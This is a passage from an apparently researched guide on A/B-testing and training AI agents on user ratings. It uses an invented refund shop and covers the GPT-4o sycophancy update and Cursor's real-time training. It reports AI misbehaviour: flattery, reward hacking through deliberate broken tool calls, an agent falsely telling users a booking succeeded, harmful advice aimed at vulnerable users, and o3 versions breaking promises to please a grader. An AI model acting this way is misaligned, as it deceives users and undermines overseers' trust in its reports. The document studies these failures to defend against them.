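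The correct value hardly matters, because with seven pairs a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from about −0.6 to 0.9. Some of the rating changes may also rest on as few as 35 ratings, which would give a margin of error of at least 14%. The overall result is stronger evidence that ratings and benchmarks disagree, since users rated GPT-5 clearly lower even though it did better on nearly every benchmark. The benchmarks can still be right, because most of them test whether an agent can finish a fully specified task alone, whereas a rating also reflects the waiting, the explanations and the back-and-forth.

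### Predicting the missing ratings

To learn more from each test, PULSE predicts how users would have rated the unrated sessions. The predictor uses 15 features. A language model labels nine of these features from the user's messages: the user's mood, the kind of task, and seven faults, such as ignoring an instruction or testing too little. A program extracts the other six from the log: the number of user messages and whether the agent used each of five version-control commands. The researchers trained three kinds of statistical model on the rated sessions and compared them with language models that read the whole session and guessed the rating.

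| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29 | 1.44 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 1.39 |
| Claude 4 | 0.23 | 2.04 |
| o3 | 0.22 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | 2.52 |

The user's mood and whether the agent had pushed code were the most informative features. Even so, the best predictor had a correlation of 0.29 with ratings, so it accounts for only about 8% of their variation.

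The language models look much worse by squared error than by correlation. Always guessing the average rating would give a squared error of at most about 1.5, and all three did worse than that. Unlike the trained models, they had no examples of how generously these users rate. Claude 4 was nearly as good as logistic regression at telling better sessions from worse ones. Correlation matters more for comparing agents, because the next step removes any constant error. Current language models may well do better than these older ones.

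### Combining ratings with predictions

PULSE combines the two by prediction-powered inference, in the PPI++ form that the refund shop used to combine reviewers' verdicts with its grader's flags. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, estimate an average as

estimate = mean rating + λ × (mean prediction on unrated sessions − mean prediction on rated sessions)

Suppose 200 customers of the refund shop's old version give ratings that average 4.10. The predictor's average is 4.00 for those same sessions and 3.80 for the unrated ones, so the difference in brackets is −0.20. The estimate is 3.90 with λ = 1 and 4.00 with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0, the shop ignores the predictions and keeps 4.10. The λ = 1 estimate is the predicted 3.80 for the unrated sessions plus 0.10, because the predictions were 0.10 too low on average for the rated sessions.

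If rated and unrated sessions are random samples of the same traffic, the difference in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ. The choice of λ affects only how much the estimate varies. As with the grader's flags, the adjustment removes some of the random variation that comes from which sessions are in the sample.

With very many unrated sessions, their mean prediction hardly varies. What still varies is the average of (rating − λ × prediction) over the n rated sessions, and its variance is

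(σ_Y² − 2λ·Cov(Y, f) + λ²·σ_f²) / n

where Y is the rating, f is the prediction and Cov is their covariance. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f) / σ_f². Substituting this value gives

σ_Y² × (1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between ratings and predictions. The width of the interval depends on the square root of the variance, so the predictions multiply it by √(1 − ρ²). The best λ is near 1 if sessions predicted to be one star better really are one star better on average, and near 0.5 if the predictor exaggerates differences twofold. With 20 unrated sessions for each rated one, as in OpenHands, the best λ is about 5% lower than this formula gives.

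To compare two versions, the team does this separately for each version and subtracts one estimate from the other. A predictor that is biased against the new version doesn't bias the comparison, because the new version's own ratings correct it. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derive a planning rule from the formula, which is that predictions reduce the number of ratings a test needs by a fraction of about ρ². They describe this as a fundamental limit when estimating a single average.

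| Correlation | Interval narrower by | What 150 ratings are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 4% | 164 |
| 0.50 | 13% | 200 |
| 0.69 (the shop's grader and its reviewers) | 28% | 286 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 417 |

### Are the intervals really 40% narrower?

Chen and colleagues report that PULSE narrowed the intervals by 39.5% on average across the four tests. According to the formula, narrowing them that much would require a correlation of about 0.80, but the best predictor reached 0.29. The paper's appendix repeats the calculation with the other two statistical models.

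| Predictor | Correlation on ratings it had not seen | Narrowing by the formula | Average narrowing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 3% | 4% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 4% | 19% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4% | 39.5% |

Logistic regression's result is about what the formula allows. The random forest's 39.5% averages four very different figures: 61.5% for the change to Claude Sonnet 4, 26% for GPT-5, 65% for the visible plan and 5.5% for memory. The paper attributes this variation to how well the predictor explains the sessions in each test. The two largest figures would require a correlation above 0.9 between the predictor and the ratings, which is hard to believe when the overall correlation is 0.29.

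Sample size doesn't explain the gap either. The paper used 150 ratings per version both with and without predictions. If the estimates with predictions had used more ratings, logistic regression would have benefited too.

A more likely cause is that the predictor was trained on the same ratings it was helping to average. A forest of 400 trees can come close to memorising its training data. Its predictions for those sessions then match the ratings far better than they would for new sessions, so the formula overestimates the predictor's accuracy. This would explain why the intervals narrow more with more flexible models while the correlation on unseen ratings hardly changes. According to the appendix, the researchers measured that correlation by five-fold cross-validation, which scores each session with a model that wasn't trained on its rating. But neither the paper nor its appendices specify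 which predictions went into the intervals, so this explanation remains unconfirmed, and the paper offers no other that accounts for the gap.

Training a predictor on the same labels used for the estimate can make confidence intervals much too narrow. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment where the true values were known. It estimated what drives house prices from 1,000 labelled houses, with a predictor trained on another 1,000. When the two sets were kept apart, PPI++ made the 90% interval for one coefficient about 6% narrower, and the interval contained the true value 88% of the time. When the predictor was trained on both sets, the interval became 66% narrower but contained the true value only 47% of the time. Coverage returned to about 90% when the predictor had 23,000 other houses to learn from, so that the reused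 labels were a small part of its training data.

If the same thing happened in PULSE, two of its findings are less certain than they look. When predictions are included, the paper reports significant gains of 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 (2.0% to 8.1%) and 3.1% for the visible plan (1.4% to 4.9%). If the ratings-only intervals were 4% narrower, both would still include zero, though only just for the plan. The preference for Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5 doesn't depend on the predictions.

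A team can avoid the problem without reserving any ratings for training. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labelled data into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine of them. Each rated session gets its prediction from the one model that wasn't trained on its rating, and each unrated session gets the average of all ten models' predictions. But Song and colleagues found that, on the house-price data, the method sometimes gave wider intervals than the labels alone when the predictor was weak, and they suggest adding a weight like λ.

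### When silent users differ from raters

All of this assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution. In OpenHands, raters sent more messages than other users (the rank-biserial correlation of 0.32 described earlier), so the assumption was not strictly true.

The refund shop would have reason to worry about the 0.20-star gap between its average predictions for rated and unrated sessions. With a correlation of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 1.2 stars in the ratings, well-scaled predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.35 stars. For 200 rated sessions, chance would rarely move the average prediction more than 0.05 stars from the average for unrated sessions. The gap therefore means that the two groups differ in ways the predictor's features capture, such as the customer's mood. The formula partly corrects for those differences, but it can't correct for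 differences in satisfaction that the features don't capture.

A comparison can still be right when both averages are wrong. If raters of the old version are g_old stars happier than its users as a whole, and raters of the new version are g_new stars happier, then

observed difference = true difference + (g_new − g_old)

A constant gap cancels. A gap that the new version changes does not, as these invented figures show.

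| | Old version | New version, same gap | New version, wider gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among raters | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| Average among all users | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Apparent change | | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| True change | | +0.10 | −0.10 |

For example, the gap could widen if the new version passed angry customers to staff before the rating question appeared. In OpenHands, the question appears after every work segment, so GPT-5's shorter sessions probably gave users fewer chances to rate. It is unknown whether this raised or lowered GPT-5's average rating.

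More complex statistical methods won't remove this error. Song and colleagues made the most expensive fifth of houses ten times as likely to have a label, and every method they tried gave biased results, including the ordinary analysis of labelled houses alone. They point out that analysts can't detect such a dependence from the data.

The shop can at least look for warning signs, starting with each version's response rate. If 4.4% of customers rate the old version and 3% rate the new one, the gap may well have changed, though equal rates don't prove that it hasn't. The shop can also follow up with a random sample of each version's customers who left no rating. With 200 answers per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.24 stars, which is precise enough to detect a serious distortion but not a small one.

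### A decision rule

Before the test starts, the shop should write down which decisions each kind of evidence can support. Suppose the test runs for two weeks, with 20,000 sessions per version.

1. **Task outcomes can block a release.** A program compares every refund with the item the customer named. With wrong refunds at 0.8% of sessions, the margin on the difference is under 0.2 percentage points, so the shop can require that the interval rule out a rise of 0.3 points.
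2. **Reviewers can block it too.** They read 200 random sessions from each version, shuffled and with the version hidden. At a fault rate of 15% the margin is about 7 points, too wide for small changes. If they find a serious new kind of fault even once, the shop searches all the new version's sessions for it before deciding.
3. **Ratings decide between versions that pass both checks.** With 880 ratings per version the margin is about 0.11 stars. The shop releases the new version if the interval rules out a loss of more than 0.15 stars and there is some gain to justify the change, in ratings, outcomes or cost.

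The evidence will sometimes conflict.

| Conflict | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Ratings rise, wrong refunds rise | Keeps the old version and reads sessions where customers approved of a mistake |
| Ratings rise, reviewers find more broken rules | Keeps the old version and checks whether the agent now gives in to customers who object |
| Ratings fall, outcomes improve | Holds the release and reads low-rated sessions from both versions |
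| Outcomes look fine, reviewers find more faults | Checks whether the program tests for those faults, then adds the missing check |
| Outcomes look worse, reviewers find nothing | Reads the sessions the program flagged, since it may be rejecting legitimate partial refunds |
| Ratings unclear, outcomes improve | Releases if the interval rules out a loss of 0.15 stars, and otherwise extends the test once, to a date fixed in advance |

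Teams are most tempted to overrule other evidence when ratings rise, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update after a favourable A/B test. Deciding what to do takes more judgement when ratings fall but outcomes improve. If customers are unhappy because the new version correctly refuses late returns, the shop should improve the wording of the refusals and test again. If they dislike having to confirm every order number, the shop has to decide how many extra questions are acceptable to prevent one wrong refund. It could first try asking only when a customer has more than one recent order.

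## Training the agent on user feedback

The refund shop has so far used feedback to find faults, build tests and choose between versions, and a person has decided what to change each time. The shop can also train the agent on ratings, which shifts its behaviour towards whatever was rated well. This saves work, but the agent also adapts to the flaws in the ratings.

### From ratings to a reward signal

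Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a number called the reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The company first trains a model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. In the reinforcement stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

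A team can train the agent directly on rated sessions, so that it repeats what got a thumbs-up and avoids what got a thumbs-down. Alternatively, the team can train a reward model to predict users' ratings and use it to score the new responses produced during training, which users haven't seen and so can't rate.

When the shop uses ratings only to measure the agent, a flaw in them stays roughly the same size, and if it affects two versions equally, it cancels out when they are compared. But training reinforces any behaviour that raises the signal, including behaviour the agent's makers never wanted. Suppose, as before, that among customers who ask for a refund after the 30-day limit, 40% approve when the agent correctly refuses and all approve when it gives in. The agent earns one point for passing a policy check, plus a weighted amount for customer approval.

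| Reward (invented) | Correct refusal | Giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check + 1.5 × approval | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| The same + 0.5 × customer returns within a month | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Policy check that misses 30% of improper refunds + 1.5 × approval | 1.6 | 1.8 |

With the rewards in the first row, training favours refusing. Adding a small bonus when customers return reverses this if they return at the same 40% and 100% rates, though the bonus would have been harmless without the approval reward. A policy check that misses some improper refunds also makes training stop favouring refusal, even if the reward weights stay the same.

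Training on user ratings can also increase selection bias. If an agent hands angry customers to staff before the rating question appears, those customers don't rate it, and its average rating rises. In an A/B test, this only distorts the results, but training on the ratings also makes such handovers more common because they raise the average.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The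 ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI said that each change, including the use of thumbs ratings, had looked beneficial by itself but "may have played a part" in combination, much as the two rewards do in the second row of the table. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that teams inside the company traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the signal's share of the blame is unknown. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

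The update had passed most of its checks. It generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

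The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering, but that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

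In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, and try some versions on volunteer users first.

Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain the change. The company was also still tracking whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, a measure on which the flattering update had done well.

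OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic replies became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live figures are the better evidence because they come from real traffic. But the card doesn't specify whether the grader used in these tests also supplied the reward. If it did, neither result would reflect sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

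OpenAI still trains on user behavior. According to the same card, the router that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question learns continuously from signals such as which responses users prefer and when they switch models. These documents don't make clear whether OpenAI still uses thumbs ratings as a reward for the chat model itself.

Making the model less flattering also hurt OpenAI commercially. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, and that some of them protested.

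### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its own coding model, Composer, on users' behaviour much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. One cycle takes about five hours.

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns them into reward signals.
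3. It calculates how to adjust the model and applies the changes.
4. It runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

Because the cycle is short, the training data comes from the model Cursor is training or a nearly identical version. With older data, Cursor would be correcting habits the model may no longer have, and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The refund shop couldn't match this pace, because in five hours it handles only about 600 sessions and receives about 26 ratings.

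In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give sample sizes or confidence intervals, or say whether the percentages are relative. If they are relative and 60% of edits survived before, 61.4% survive now. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 20,000 edits per version, which Cursor could easily collect. The greater concern is that Cursor also trains on evidence like kept edits and complaints, so this test has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

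Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which training raised the reward signal without making the agent more useful. In the first, Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a penalty. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the agent succeeds at a hard task 30% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.4 points on average, while a broken call in effect earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

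In the second case, Composer asked too many questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask users for clarification when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this by monitoring the editing rate, and changed the reward function to stabilise that rate. The post doesn't give the new function. At the refund shop, a simple version might allow one question without penalty when a customer has several recent orders and apply a small penalty for each one after that.

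Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, an agent that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and will object. They reason that if the reward accurately captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

The argument depends on that condition. GPT-4o's users exposed the flattery only after the full release, by complaining publicly. In the earlier A/B test, thumbs ratings and return visits had favored the flattering model. Even Cursor's own examples give the argument little support, since staff discovered the drop in edits through monitoring.

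Users are most likely to expose an agent's cheating when they can see it and it causes them an immediate problem, such as code that won't run. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, so that feedback doesn't reflect a security flaw found a month later. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, in which case users would give feedback less often but could judge a finished result.

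### Training on simulated users

Researchers had seen similar problems in simulations before the GPT-4o update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the small model talked to the users, another language model rated its replies, and the researchers trained the small model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

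One of their settings closely resembles the refund shop. An agent tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the agent mentioned the error. After several rounds of training, the agent told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

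In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The trained model encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. The vulnerable users were easy to pick out because the text describing them implied that they were gullible or dependent, but the researchers report that the result held without that cue. This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. At the refund shop, 2% of users would be 400 people a week, and a random review of 200 sessions would include about four of them.

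Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour, with mixed results. When they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking agent stopped lying about success but more often nudged users away from booking. Adding standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a team that relied on those tests would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

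These were small models, now out of date, and the researchers deliberately built simulated users whose ratings rewarded bad conduct. The experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often it happens with real people. Training with simulated users can also improve agents. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with them in eight environments and reports more effective and efficient conversations. The gains carried over to other simulated users and, in some evaluations, to real ones. The outcome depends on what the simulated users reward and what they can see.

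### Learning from the user's next message

A user's next message often shows which part of an answer was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort the user messages in a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user was trying again with some form of feedback, while only 1.25% were praise.

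The researchers had a small model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer based on the feedback. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, using a summary of that user's preferences. To test the trained model, they had OpenAI's o3 compare the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

| Small model | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
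| Trained on rewrites made without seeing the feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% |

About 70% of the improvement therefore came without using the wording of the feedback, though users' complaints apparently still determined which answers to rewrite. Ten people who judged 50 replies each also preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

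Much of the benefit depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard weak examples, including rewrites that scored lower than the original answer. On their test of real users' requests, training raised the score by 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. This fits the earlier suspicion that unfiltered complaints can make a model worse at answering other people. The method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that experiment used simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong.

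Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to use the next message without a rewrite or a separate reward model. They show the model its old answer twice, once with the user's next message and once without, and compare how likely it finds each token:

advantage = log (probability with the next message / probability without it)

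Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for only YES or NO, the model adds a sentence about water being wet, and the user complains. Suppose the probability of the word "water" falls from 60% to 5% when the complaint is added to the model's context. The word's advantage is then log(0.05 / 0.60), or about −2.5, so training discourages the extra sentence without discouraging the "YES". If the user's next message is about something else, the advantages are close to zero.

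Researchers trained several models on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback. They repeated the training for one of the models, Qwen3-8B, using 14,000 conversations chosen at random.

| Test | Before | After chosen conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
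| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The improvements are modest, and some of those on random conversations are too small to distinguish from noise. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on general requests but lost 1.2 on mathematics and coding. The tests covered only single answers, so they don't show whether the method would improve an agent that calls tools.

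For the headphones session, the result would depend on which message the shop used. Nothing in "Great, thank you" would lower the probability the model assigns to order number 5180, so training would leave the mistake alone or reinforce it. If staff attached the customer's later complaint to the original session, the same calculation could discourage the wrong number at the step where the agent used it.

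Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish well-meaning feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. In their simulations, a model adapted to one user's preferred style and, after 50 interactions, beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. Customers who demanded exceptions to the refund policy might similarly shift a shared agent.

### Siding with the grader

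Replacing users with an automatic grader doesn't remove the problem, because a model can adapt to the grader too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the roles reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. For a late version, the copy taught that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy taught that it rewards honesty did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also increasingly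 chose the coding style the grader supposedly rewarded over the one users supposedly preferred, though the trend varied between tasks. An agent that does well in tests may therefore be following what it has learned about the tests, so the refund shop should also check how the agent behaves in ordinary live sessions.

### Safeguards for the refund agent

The shop should correct its ratings before training on them. In its invented sample of 1,000 sessions, 90 of the 200 disapprovals were for correct work, so treating every disapproval as a failure would make 45% of the penalties wrong. Approvals are more reliable, since only 40 of 800 were for mistakes. The shop should use the database and reviewers' verdicts to relabel sessions whose ratings don't match whether the work was correct. Deleting approved mistakes instead would leave them without a penalty, as happened with Cursor's broken tool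 calls. The shop should also limit how many sessions any one customer can contribute.

Next, the shop should limit how much approval can count by giving no reward to any session that fails the policy check. In the earlier table, an agent could make up for a broken rule by pleasing the customer. Under the new rule, with the check that misses 30% of improper refunds and an approval weight of 1.5, giving in would earn 0.75 on average, compared with 1.6 for refusing. In this example, refusing would earn more at any approval weight as long as the check catches at least 60% of improper refunds. The rule would not deter any kind of concession the check always misses, such as a voucher worth as much as the refund.

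The shop also needs fixed tests for the side effects it can foresee, and it must not use those tests for training. One test might have a customer insist three times that the limit is 60 days, and another might make the refund tool fail without the customer's knowledge. Since training can produce behaviour that targets only a few people, the simulated customers should include some who are desperate or easily persuaded. If the agent has no failures in 300 varied runs, its true failure rate on such cases is probably below 1%.

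Some side effects will be unforeseen, so the shop should track how often the agent does ordinary things, such as refusing a request, asking a question, making a failed tool call, handing over to staff, or ending a session before the rating question appears. If the agent normally refuses a refund in 10% of sessions, a fall to 8% would be visible within a day, because the margin of error with about 2,860 sessions a day is 1.1 percentage points. The fall might have a harmless cause, such as fewer late requests, but someone should read the sessions before training continues.

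The shop should release a new version first to staff, then to perhaps 1% of customers, then to 10%. At each stage it should compare the new version with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. A version that is 1% worse than the last one will pass most tests, but twenty such steps in a row would make the agent 18% worse. Reviewers should also have approved the reference version so that the shop can safely return to it, whereas OpenAI had to fall back on a version that was itself too flattering.

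Finally, the shop's rule for A/B tests already lets reviewers block a release, but here any reviewer should be able to stop the new version by pointing to sessions that trouble them, even if they can't measure or name the fault. The release can go ahead once someone has explained those sessions or repaired the agent. Good ratings shouldn't be enough to override the objection, because the shop has trained the agent to earn them. This rule will sometimes delay a good version by a few days. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the OpenAI team that objected to the GPT-4o update had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy before the launch.
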